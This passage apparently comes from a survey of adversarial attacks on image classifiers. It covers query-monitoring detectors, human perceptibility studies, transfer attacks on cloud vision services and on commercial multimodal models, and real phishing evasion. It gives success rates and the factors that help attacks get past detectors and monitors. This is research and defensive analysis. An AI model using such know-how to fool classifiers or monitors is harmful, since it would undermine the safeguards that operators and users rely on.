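| PGD | 20 | 0.810 | 0.874 |
| Carlini-Wagner style | 40 | 0.835 | 0.885 |
| APGD style | 100 | 0.877 | 0.912 |

GraphRectify detected the attacks with more steps more easily, even though the attackers knew everything about it, probably because they did not use that knowledge well. Each attack gave equal, fixed weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, and the extra steps may have mostly made the classifier's answer more wrong. These AUROC values are therefore upper bounds on the detector's performance against the best attack within the budget, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far call for tests with stronger adaptive attacks.

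The attacks cut the classifier's accuracy from 85% to 9%. At a fixed threshold, GraphRectify correctly classified only 70.8% of inputs as normal or altered, much less than one might expect from its AUROC of 0.877. The operator has to choose a threshold in advance, and an attack that lowers every altered image's suspicion score can push many of them below it, even if they still mostly rank above normal images.

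The final comparison did not include attackers who were unaware of the detector, so it cannot show how much knowledge of the detector helped attackers. It also gives no direct comparison with the frequency, weight-change and occlusion detectors, whose results all come from unaware attackers. Those results are not worst-case claims, so Tramèr's theorem does not cover them.

### Monitoring the stream of queries

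An attacker who searches on the target sends many nearly identical inputs, so an operator can detect the search even if every input looks normal on its own. In 2019, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed a monitor that works in this way:

1. Convert each query into a short list of numbers, using a network trained to give similar images similar lists.
2. Compare the new list with those from the same account's earlier queries.
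3. Calculate the average distance to the closest ones.
4. Raise an alarm if that distance is unusually small.

Suppose the monitor averages the distances from each new query to the three nearest earlier ones and raises an alarm when the average is below 0.5. A user who uploads unrelated holiday photographs might have distances of 2.1, 2.4 and 3.0, an average of 2.5. Someone who repeatedly submits slightly altered versions of one image might have distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, an average of 0.13.

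Blacklight, a system published in 2022, replaces these lists with sets of short fingerprints calculated from parts of the image. Two nearly identical images share many fingerprints, which a computer can look up quickly in a large database. The fingerprints don't depend on which account sent the query, so an attacker who opens a new account can still be detected. In its published evaluation, Blacklight identified all eight query attacks tested, often after only a few queries.

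This kind of detection gathers the most evidence on attackers who get the least information from the target, because they need the most queries, while a white-box attacker needs none. If an operator returns only labels instead of scores, the attacker has to search for longer, which also gives the monitor more evidence.

Surrogates also reduce the evidence available to a monitor. In tests by Suya's group, Square Attack averaged 2,317 queries per image on its own and 117 when samples from four surrogates were tried first. If the images that failed to transfer were about as hard to attack as the average image, roughly 5% of the images accounted for almost all of these 117 queries. The monitor would record a long series of queries for those images and nothing unusual for the other 95%. The average of 117 therefore overstates the evidence that a typical successful attack leaves.

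Training a substitute model on the target's answers falls between these cases. In the Papernot group's method, six rounds starting from 100 images produce 100 families of 64 related images, which a similarity monitor might detect. It must do so while the substitute is being trained, because the attacker doesn't need to query the target after that.

The perturbation budget affects query monitoring less directly. A larger budget can make successive queries less similar, but it can also shorten the search.

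#### The cost of false alarms

Normal users also send similar images, such as consecutive frames of a video, several photographs of the same object, or a picture and a cropped copy of it. A monitor that treats similarity as evidence of an attack must allow for these uses, and it would need different thresholds for a photo library and a security camera.

False alarms also accumulate over an account's history. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one normal query in 1,000 and the errors are independent. A customer who sends 1,000 queries then has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. That may be acceptable if the service only refuses the flagged query, but not if it closes the account. To keep this chance below 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about one normal query in 100,000. With a threshold that strict, an attacker could send more queries before the first alarm.

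## Studies of what people notice

Researchers who limit the norm of a change usually assume that people won't notice a small enough change. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used norms in their attacks. None of the 27 gave evidence that the norm matched human perception, and about half had adopted it because other papers used it.

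### Equal norms, different appearance

A norm measures how much the pixels change but ignores where the changes are. Suppose an attacker brightens 100 pixels of a plain grey image by 0.2. The change has an L0 size of 100, an L1 size of 20, an L2 size of 2 and an L∞ size of 0.2, whether the pixels are scattered or form a ten-by-ten square. Scattered pixels look like faint grain, while the square has edges and looks like an object. Moving a detailed photograph one pixel sideways changes most of its pixels, yet the photograph looks the same.

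Sen's group tested this on photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants pressed a key to increase a change step by step and submitted the first version that looked different from the original. The researchers kept the 42 of 68 participants who passed all four attention checks.

In two versions of the cat photograph, the change affected the red values of 288 pixels. The median participant noticed a change of 62 on the 0-to-255 scale when these pixels were scattered, but only 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. At each step, the change has the same size in both versions under every norm, so no norm can explain the difference.

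In the panda photograph, participants noticed a change to a large central square at a median of 6, but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5, even though the whole-picture change is larger at each step by every norm except L∞, under which the two are equal. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal. They also tested three other measures of similarity, including the distance between a neural network's features, and none matched people's judgements. The L3 norm, which attackers rarely use, came closest.

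The results also roughly indicate when people notice a real attack. For FGSM on the panda, the median just-noticeable change had an L1 size of about 1.07 million. That averages about 4/255 for each of the image's 268,203 colour values, a quarter of the budget in many transfer tests. But participants could return to the original at any time, so someone who sees only the altered image would probably notice only a larger change.

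#### Naming the object

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether people could still name what an altered image showed, not whether they noticed the alteration. They asked 399 people to label small images of digits or objects. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial samples, and a third saw images with changes of about the same norm, designed to mislead people as well as the network.

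| Change | Unaltered | Ordinary samples | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, about 4–5% of pixels (L0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Objects, L2 size of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Objects, L∞ size of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures are the share of correct labels. A researcher edited the misleading digits by hand. For the objects, the researchers kept structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small regions, high in the ordinary samples and low in the misleading ones. SSIM can also fail. When Sharif and colleagues swapped one actor's face for another's, the result scored 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the original, higher than the 0.87 for a noisy copy of the original.

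If most people read an altered 3 as an 8, a classifier that labels it an 8 has arguably made no mistake. A norm budget can therefore allow images that are not adversarial samples. Participants weren't asked whether they noticed the alterations, so the experiment doesn't show how many did.

### Four query attacks at one budget

*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) asked people to pick out suspicious images. It covered 20 attacks, some of which used backdoors, and collected more than 30,000 labels. People could notice most of the attacks.

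In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared people with an automatic detector. They studied Square Attack and three other score-based attacks:

- **SimBA** changes one pixel value at a time and keeps the changes that help.
- **SimBA-DCT** does the same with waves that spread across the image, mostly slow ones.
- **ECLIPSE**, the researchers' own method, estimates a gradient from queries and blurs it before changing the image. It uses a surrogate to choose which parts of the image to test.

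The researchers used each attack to try to make a classifier label pictures of cats as dogs, with the same L∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) for every attack. They then showed 127 people a mixture of unaltered and altered pictures, one at a time, and asked how visible any alteration was, from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible).

For the automatic test, the researchers trained a separate detector for each attack. The detectors used the strength of the waves in each image, much like the frequency detectors described earlier.

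| Attack | Queries needed | People's scores of 0 or 1 | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | Fewer | 82% | 0.73 |
| ECLIPSE | More | 63% | 0.50 |
| SimBA | More | 27% | 0.63 |
| Square Attack | Fewer | 9% | 0.96 |

The two attacks that needed fewer queries were the easiest for the detector to catch. People noticed Square Attack most and SimBA-DCT least, so an efficient search does not have to leave visible marks. SimBA was slow and conspicuous. Four attacks are too few to establish a general relationship between efficiency and stealth, but they show that an attack can be harder for people to notice and easier for a detector to catch than another.

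In ECLIPSE, blurring the estimated gradient cut the median number of queries from 12,870 to 8,125 and lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.68 to chance level (0.50). But more than half of the participants found the version with blurring more visible than the one without.

Human scores varied widely at the same budget, which is further evidence against using L∞ as a measure of visibility. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the pattern, because some attacks may have altered many more pixels than others. The detector test used a budget of 0.1, twice that of the survey, so the human and detector results are for different images. The participants came from a student mailing list and social media, and Panebianco and colleagues believe most were under 30.

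Many websites compress uploaded images as JPEGs, which can weaken an attack before the image reaches the classifier. Panebianco's group compressed its samples this way and reports that ECLIPSE succeeded in 89% of cases. This figure counts a sample as a success if its score for the chosen class fell by less than 0.3. But ECLIPSE stops as soon as that score passes 0.5, so a sample that loses nearly 0.3 may no longer fool the classifier. Only 19% of ECLIPSE's samples lost less than 0.05, compared with 15% for Square Attack, 2% for SimBA and 1% for SimBA-DCT, the attack that people noticed least.

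### Attacks without a norm budget

Unrestricted attacks have no norm budget and make large changes meant to look natural, such as giving a wall a different colour. Since no norm limits the changes, only people can confirm that they look natural. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) developed *SCOOTER*, a standard procedure for testing this with human participants, and applied it to six attacks.

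#### Choosing the raters

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and accepted only fluent English speakers who said they were not colour-blind. Recruits then took a colour-vision test and an image-pair test, in which they had to pick the altered image in at least five of six pairs. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the image-pair test and 5 failed later attention checks. Another 16 dropped out or had technical problems, which left 74. Some of those who failed the colour test were probably not paying attention, since they never chose the option "I don't see a digit".

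Each rater saw 50 real photographs, 50 altered ones and six attention checks in random order. They rated each image from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack counted as imperceptible only if a statistical test showed that the average ratings of real and altered images differed by less than 0.2. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which could happen because the study had too few raters.

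Fazlija's group repeatedly drew 50 raters from each of the first three experiments. The averages barely changed between draws, so they used 50 raters in the remaining experiments. This check probably overstates how precise a new study of 50 raters would be, because two of the experiments had only 61 raters, and any two groups of 50 drawn from the same 61 people share at least 39 members. The gaps the study found are so large that this does not affect its main result.

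#### Colour changes and image generators

Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv, the simplest, shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture. cAdv recolours selected regions, and NCF gives each region colours that are realistic for that type of object. The other three use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. DiffAttack alters the diffusion model's internal representation of the photograph, AdvPP searches for images that keep the original's meaning but mislead the classifier, and ACA often produces a new picture that only vaguely resembles the original.

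The target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and the raters saw only images that had fooled it. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate every image on the same scale.

| Attack | Fooled the target | People: altered | People: real | GPT-4o: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv (colour) | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | −0.91 |
| cAdv (colour) | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | −1.41 |
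| NCF (colour) | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | −1.50 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | −1.51 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | −0.63 |

No attack was close to imperceptible. Even for AdvPP, the gap between real and altered images was 1.1 points, more than five times the allowed difference. The diffusion attacks averaged −1.02 on altered images and the colour attacks −1.47, but SemAdv scored better than four of the five more complex attacks. SemAdv did better than ACA on altered images, but ACA had a slightly smaller gap because it also made raters less sure about the real photographs.

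Raters in the AdvPP and ACA experiments took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 or 19 in the other experiments, and gave the real photographs lower scores. An attack that is hard to spot can therefore slow reviewers down and cause false alarms.

Fazlija and colleagues' table suggests that attacks that fool the target model more often look less natural, although they conclude that success and imperceptibility are not correlated. The least successful attack looked the most natural, and the most successful looked the least natural. The rank correlation between success rate and how altered the images looked is 0.83 across the six attacks, too few to rule out chance. Selection may also have affected the ratings, because AdvPP's come from about 240 images on which it worked and NCF's from more than 2,700. The smaller set may contain photographs that were easier to attack without visible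 changes.

The group found almost no relationship between how natural the images looked and how widely they transferred to four other networks. The four networks had no adversarial training, and the researchers had made the images to fool a hardened target, which may require more visible changes than fooling an ordinary one.

#### GPT-4o as a rater

GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 96% of the real photographs. It gave negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the images from each of four attacks, but to only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's. People also found AdvPP the hardest to detect, and GPT-4o's average rating for it was on the "real" side of the scale. Rating a full set of 2,966 images would cost about $5, compared with about $293 for a study with people. A researcher could use GPT-4o to reject an obviously visible attack, but not to show that an attack is imperceptible. The study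 did not test newer models.

Standard measures of image quality did worse. Combined into one ranking, they placed NCF first, although people found its images the most obviously altered.

### Raters and busy reviewers

The raters in these studies were looking for alterations. The advertisement for *SCOOTER* read, "How good are you at detecting modified images?" Its raters studied examples of edited pictures, could join a leaderboard for correct answers, and saw as many altered images as real ones. Panebianco's group also asked about alterations in every question. A content moderator who checks hundreds of uploads for something else, and may see an adversarial sample once a year, would probably miss more alterations.

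People can also notice an edit without suspecting an attack. *SCOOTER* told raters to count social-media filters and black-and-white conversion as modifications. On a photo-sharing site, a reviewer might notice that someone has recoloured a picture and still approve it, because many users do the same. An expert who can compare the picture with the original, as Sen's participants could, might catch changes that the other studies' raters missed.

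Researchers could measure what reviewers would catch by giving them an ordinary task, adding a few altered images without warning, and counting how many they report. Sharif's group came closest to this design because its participants only had to label images, but they had no way to report one that looked wrong. Their confidence fell from 4.45 to 3.98 on a five-point scale for ordinary adversarial samples with an L∞ size of 0.1, so some may have sensed a problem that the study never asked about.

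## Tests on commercial services and records of real attacks

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the target model and knew how it worked. Someone attacking a commercial service doesn't know the model's design or training data and sees only the answers the company returns. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether laboratory findings about transfer hold for such services.

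### Four image-recognition services in 2022

The researchers attacked Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They tested how well the services named objects in photographs from ten ImageNet classes and classified faces as male or female, though Google's service did not offer the second task. They made every adversarial sample on a surrogate model and sent the service only the finished image. They combined nine attack methods with surrogates that differed in architecture, depth and training, for a total of 180 settings. For each task, they applied every setting to the same 200 images, which produced 36,000 adversarial samples.

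Attacks with a fixed budget could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 25/255. Mao's group chose this limit by eye as the largest change people should not notice, but they concede that it leaves some mild visible noise. They describe their experiments as a stress test.

#### Scoring an answer with many labels

Commercial services such as Rekognition return a list of labels with confidence scores, whereas a laboratory classifier picks one class. For a photograph of a baseball, Rekognition returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. A test based only on the top label would count this as an error. For a handwritten zero, Rekognition returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol" but not the digit, so we may learn little about such a service from results on MNIST.

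For each class and service, the researchers read the answers to unaltered images and listed the labels that they would accept as correct. They ignored labels below a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. They then measured two rates:

- The **misclassification rate** is the share of samples for which no acceptable label for the true class remains.
- The **matching rate** is the share for which the service returns an acceptable label for the wrong class that the surrogate chose.

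A sample can match without being misclassified. If the surrogate mistakes a baseball for a weapon and the service returns both "Baseball" and "Weapon", the sample counts as a match even though the correct label is still there. Neither rate is adjusted for what the unaltered images would have scored.

On object classification with ResNet surrogates, the average misclassification rate was 23.2% for Google, 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for AWS and 6.4% for Alibaba. Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the services by these figures, because the thresholds and lists of accepted labels differ. On faces, the average error rates ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%, depending on the service and the person's gender.

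The choice of attack also made a large difference. The table gives averages across the four services, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients for object classification. R-FGSM makes a random change before applying FGSM.

| Attack | Misclassified | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 22% | 6% |
| FGSM | 21% | 9% |
| R-FGSM | 14% | 9% |
| PGD, ten steps | 14% | 9% |
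| Several steps towards the least likely class | 14% | 4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 9% | 4% |
| DeepFool | 9% | 8% |

### Comparing the services with laboratory models

#### Steps and the size of the change

As in several laboratory tests, single-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones. FGSM's misclassification rate was seven points higher than PGD's, although their matching rates were the same. Mao and colleagues suggest that attacks that use too much information from the surrogate are less likely to transfer.

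The results for R-FGSM fit the other explanation for this pattern, that FGSM makes larger changes within the same budget. R-FGSM takes only one gradient step, yet it did no better than PGD. In its usual form, R-FGSM uses half the budget to shift each pixel in a random direction and the other half to shift it in the direction of the gradient's sign. The two shifts cancel when they have opposite signs, which leaves about half the pixels unchanged. If Mao's group used this form, the size of the changes may explain part of FGSM's lead over PGD.

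The group's analysis of perturbation size supports this. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. Changing all of them by 0.1 gives an L2 size of 88.7, while changing half of them gives 62.7, although the L∞ size is 0.1 in both cases. Across the attacks, the correlation with the misclassification rate was above 0.8 for L2 size and at most 0.41 for L∞ size.

The weak L∞ correlation is partly a result of the design. Most of the attacks had the same L∞ limit, and the iterative ones reached it, so L∞ size could not explain the differences between them. The L∞ budget may still matter, because doubling it would also double the L2 size of an FGSM sample. The finding shows only that attacks with the same L∞ budget can change an image by very different amounts.

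The researchers then tested the effect of perturbation size without using gradients. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1, trying up to 1,000 random patterns per image until one fooled the surrogate. Google misclassified 39.1% of these samples, Baidu 36.7%, Alibaba 25.4% and AWS 16.5%. The average is 29%, higher than for any attack in the table.

This suggests that much of the untargeted success at 0.1 comes from general damage to the image rather than a weakness shared by the surrogate and the service. Wang, Zheng and colleagues raised the same suspicion about 16/255 in 2026. But the comparison is imperfect, because images on which random noise can fool a surrogate are probably easier to attack in general. Mao's group found separately that samples transferred better if the surrogate had already misclassified the original image. The service may also have misclassified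 some of those originals before anyone altered them.

#### The surrogate's depth

Demontis's group found that simpler surrogates usually transfer better, but on the cloud services, surrogate depth had no consistent effect. ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well on objects, while on faces the 50-layer network did about two points worse than the 18-layer one. Among VGG surrogates, the 16-layer network raised the misclassification rate by 7.8 points over the 11-layer one, but the 13-layer and 19-layer networks made no difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that a surrogate of suitable depth works better than both simpler and deeper ones.

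The disagreement is mostly about what "simple" means. Demontis and colleagues compared models by how strongly they were regularised and how much their losses varied, while Mao's group counted layers. A shallow network can still have an irregular loss. The task matters too, since a two-layer network like those Demontis and colleagues used reached only about 15% accuracy on the ten object classes, too low to be a useful surrogate. Mao's group confirmed the earlier study's claim about gradient size when they tested it on a target they could inspect.

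The evidence for an ideal depth is also thin. If depth were responsible, the 13-layer and 19-layer VGG networks should show some of the benefit. An advantage at exactly 16 layers could equally come from the particular network the researchers used.

Pretraining the surrogate on all of ImageNet made it about five points more accurate. On objects, it lowered one measure of attack success, the misclassification rate, by 1.8 points and raised the other, the matching rate, by 2.0 points. Mao and colleagues argue that no single notion of similarity between surrogate and target can account for this. The effects are small, but they are another reason to doubt Cox and Bunzel's proposal that a defender can estimate the risk of transfer from one similarity score.

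#### Large confidence margins

Carlini and Wagner found that raising the confidence margin κ eventually made almost every sample transfer between small MNIST networks. On the cloud services, a large κ often did not help. With one surrogate, raising κ from 60 to 200 did not improve transfer to AWS, and the attack produced fewer samples because it more often ran out of iterations before reaching the margin.

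Part of the problem is that κ has no fixed scale. In the earlier example of raw scores of 10, 8 and 6, multiplying all three by ten raises the margin between the top two from 2 to 20 without changing any decision. Mao's group therefore also measured the gap between the two highest probabilities, which changes less with the scale, rising from 0.75 to almost 1 in this example. Success on the services increased almost linearly with the probability gap but had no reliable relationship with the raw margin.

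The probability gap cannot explain the older result, though, because the gap is already above 0.999 at a raw margin of 10, yet transfer between the MNIST networks kept rising until κ reached 20. The range of κ is a simpler explanation for the flat result on AWS. Even the distilled MNIST target needed a κ of only 40, so values from 60 to 200 may already be above the range where κ affects transfer. Transfer probably levelled off so far below 100% because the target was unknown.

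The researchers set κ to 0 in the main comparison, so it did not test high margins. The Carlini-Wagner attack's 9% rate therefore applies to minimum-distance samples.

#### Targeted transfer

Mao and colleagues dispute the earlier conclusion that targeted samples almost never transfer, because the average matching rate on the four services ranged from 2.9% to 10.0%. Most of the difference comes from how they measured transfer. The "target" was whatever wrong class the surrogate chose, and a sample could count as a match even if the correct label remained in the service's answer. Some photographs may also have contained something that fit the wrong class before they were altered. The two attacks that aimed at a class chosen in advance had matching rates of only about 4%.

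### Commercial multimodal models in 2026

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence of targeted transfer. The targets included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, commercial models that accept images and answer in text. FRA-Attack alters one photograph so that the model describes a different one. It does this by making the altered image's internal representations similar to those of the second photograph in three surrogates, all versions of CLIP, an openly available model that links images with text.

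To score free-form answers, the researchers had the commercial model describe both the altered image and the photograph that the attacker wanted it to see. GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success. With 1,000 pairs of photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 steps, the success rate was 44.5% on GPT-5.4, 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. These rates depend heavily on the threshold, and lowering it to 0.3 raised them to 75.4%, 94.2% and 84.4%.

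Letting the models reason before answering changed the attack's success rates by less than three percentage points. The researchers suggest that the attack corrupts the information the model extracts from the input, and that further reasoning cannot recover what was lost.

The group also varied the budget and the number of steps separately, using 100 pairs of photographs. The table gives the average success rate on the three models.

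| Budget, with 300 steps | Success | Steps, with a budget of 16/255 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% | 50 | 29.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% | 100 | 48.7% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% | 300 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% | 500 | 62.3% |

Each percentage is based on 300 results, one per pair per model. The gain from 300 to 500 steps is seven successes, which could easily be chance, but the other differences are much larger. Yuan and colleagues report that the 100-pair results come within three points of the 1,000-pair results. This is true of the average but not of every model. The smaller sample gave 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 76.8% in the larger one, and 55% for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 50.8%.

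The budget results agree with the laboratory tests in which transfer collapsed at 4/255. Participants in Sen's study, who could look back at the original, began to notice FGSM changes at roughly the same size. The images and attacks differ, but the comparison suggests that changes small enough to escape notice under careful inspection rarely transferred to these services. The researchers consider 32/255 far too large to be imperceptible.

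#### Why more steps helped

In the 2016 tests by Kurakin and colleagues, samples made in 20 steps transferred worse than samples made in one, but in the tests on commercial models, success doubled when the number of steps rose from 50 to 300. One likely reason is that the goals differed. A large, crude change can be enough to make a model give some wrong answer, but making it describe one particular photograph requires a more precise change. Targeted transfer in the laboratory also improved over hundreds of steps.

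The two experiments also cover different ranges of step counts. FRA-Attack changes each pixel value by at most 1/255 per step, so it needs at least 16 steps to use the full budget. The shortest run had 50 steps, and nobody tested an attack that takes one large step.

Another likely reason is that the attack is less prone to overfitting to one surrogate. By the loss-variance argument, a change that has to work on three surrogates is less likely to end at a peak that exists in only one. When Yuan's group used one surrogate instead of three, the average success rate fell from 60% to about 14%. Removing momentum instead lowered it to 38%. The attack also filters out fine detail in the gradient, which the researchers believe is often specific to the surrogate. On the 1,000 pairs, removing this filter lowered the success rate by 5.5 points on GPT-5.4 and 4.1 on Claude Opus 4.6 but raised it by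 2.3 on Gemini 3 Flash.

These tests show what raises success at a given number of steps, but not why more steps help, because none of them also varied the number of steps. A direct test would repeat the runs of 50 to 500 steps with a single surrogate. If overfitting explains the older results, success should peak early and then fall.

Neither study of commercial services measured whether the operators noticed the samples.

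### What real attackers have done

Researchers built all the attacks described so far. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what criminals do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, they started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial samples or the use of gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to find web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 pages fell close to the detector's decision boundary, and experts had to check them by hand. They report that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small part of the rest and found simple tricks that attackers had used for decades.

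PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes what appears to be the same case. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company name (25 times), blurring the logo (23) and cropping the logo (20). Other tricks were leaving out the name or logo and stretching the logo. These changes got past the model that compares pages visually, but other parts of the detection system still identified the pages as phishing.

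Some of these pages may not be adversarial samples, since a logo could be blurred because a careless criminal used a poor copy. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted.

#### Whole systems and the cost of an attack

A real attacker also has to get past more than one model. Facebook's spam detector, another of the paper's cases, has four layers. The upper layers, not all of which use machine learning, are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system does not respond immediately, so a spammer may not learn which action led to detection. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often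 study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system.

The third case shows why the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who needs working pages quickly might prefer the third-placed team's approach. The contest gave teams an incentive to save queries, however, which a real attacker may not have.

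Academic work rarely measures such costs. Four leading security conferences published 1,549 papers between 2019 and 2021, and Apruzzese's group found 88 among them on attacks against machine learning. Only three of those 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. The group quotes the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who considers the optimisation cheap and thinks the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious features in common. If he is right, the extra gradient steps that matter so much in transfer experiments would be a minor expense for a criminal business.

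Extra computation can also bring little benefit. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) increased the number of candidate changes that a gradient-based attack tried at each step. The attack succeeded more often, but with diminishing returns, because it had already used the gradient to find the most useful changes. The paper assumes that real attackers without gradients would try changes at random, but this isn't based on observing them.

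#### Records from 2025 and 2026

More recent records also describe evasion without gradients. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) covers messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed every security layer in place. The researchers had to build their own analysis system to deal with cloaking, in which a site hides its malicious content from automated visitors.

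Cloaking needs no adversarial sample, because the attacker shows the scanner a harmless page and keeps the malicious one away from it. Labeling the harmless page as harmless is correct, so a classifier that resisted every small change to its input would do no better.

A defender can look for connections between sites. Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* describes a system that does this for campaigns that hide their content. Starting from 600 difficult web addresses, it found 192,407 more in six months, 92% of which were later flagged by at least one engine in a multi-engine scanning service. The system relies on attackers reusing infrastructure, so it struggles when they do not.

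For network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. It bases this on earlier work by Apruzzese and others, not a new search.

### Which attacks reach the records

These records include only attacks that someone noticed, and how they were noticed affects which attackers appear. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, explain how one company, which they call Sigma, collected its cases. Its detector gives each page a confidence score for imitating a known brand, then blocks pages with high scores and treats those with low scores as benign. Only the pages in between go to human analysts, and all the study's examples came from this group.

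An invented example shows the effect. Suppose skilled attackers make 100 phishing pages and other attackers make 900.

| Detector's score | Skilled attackers | Other attackers | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 600 | Blocked |
| Middle | 20 | 270 | Checked by analysts |
| Low | 70 | 30 | Treated as benign |

Skilled attackers made only 7% of the 290 phishing pages that the analysts see, but 70% of the pages that the detector treated as benign. The better an attacker is at lowering the detector's score, the less likely their pages are to appear in the company's records. The analysts would therefore miss an attack that leaves a large confidence margin, but would see one that stops near the boundary.

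Most of the pages that Sigma supplied were poorly made. Draganovic's group showed a selection of good and bad ones to 126 people without mentioning phishing, which avoids the priming that affected the image studies. Most participants easily recognised some pages, but others deceived almost everyone, including IT experts. The sample probably under-represents skilled attackers, yet it still contains pages that fool both the detector and its users.

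The messages in the study by Boulila and colleagues have a different bias. They had completely evaded the automatic defences, but each was recognised and reported by a recipient, so the sample leaves out messages that fooled the recipient too. Records based on shared infrastructure leave out attackers who use a new server for each campaign.

None of this shows that real attackers use gradients. If a blurred logo works, they have little reason to do anything more complicated. But it may be impossible to tell from the final input how the attacker found it, because a person and an optimisation program could both arrive at the same crop or misspelled name. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and call for forensic methods that could tell the difference.
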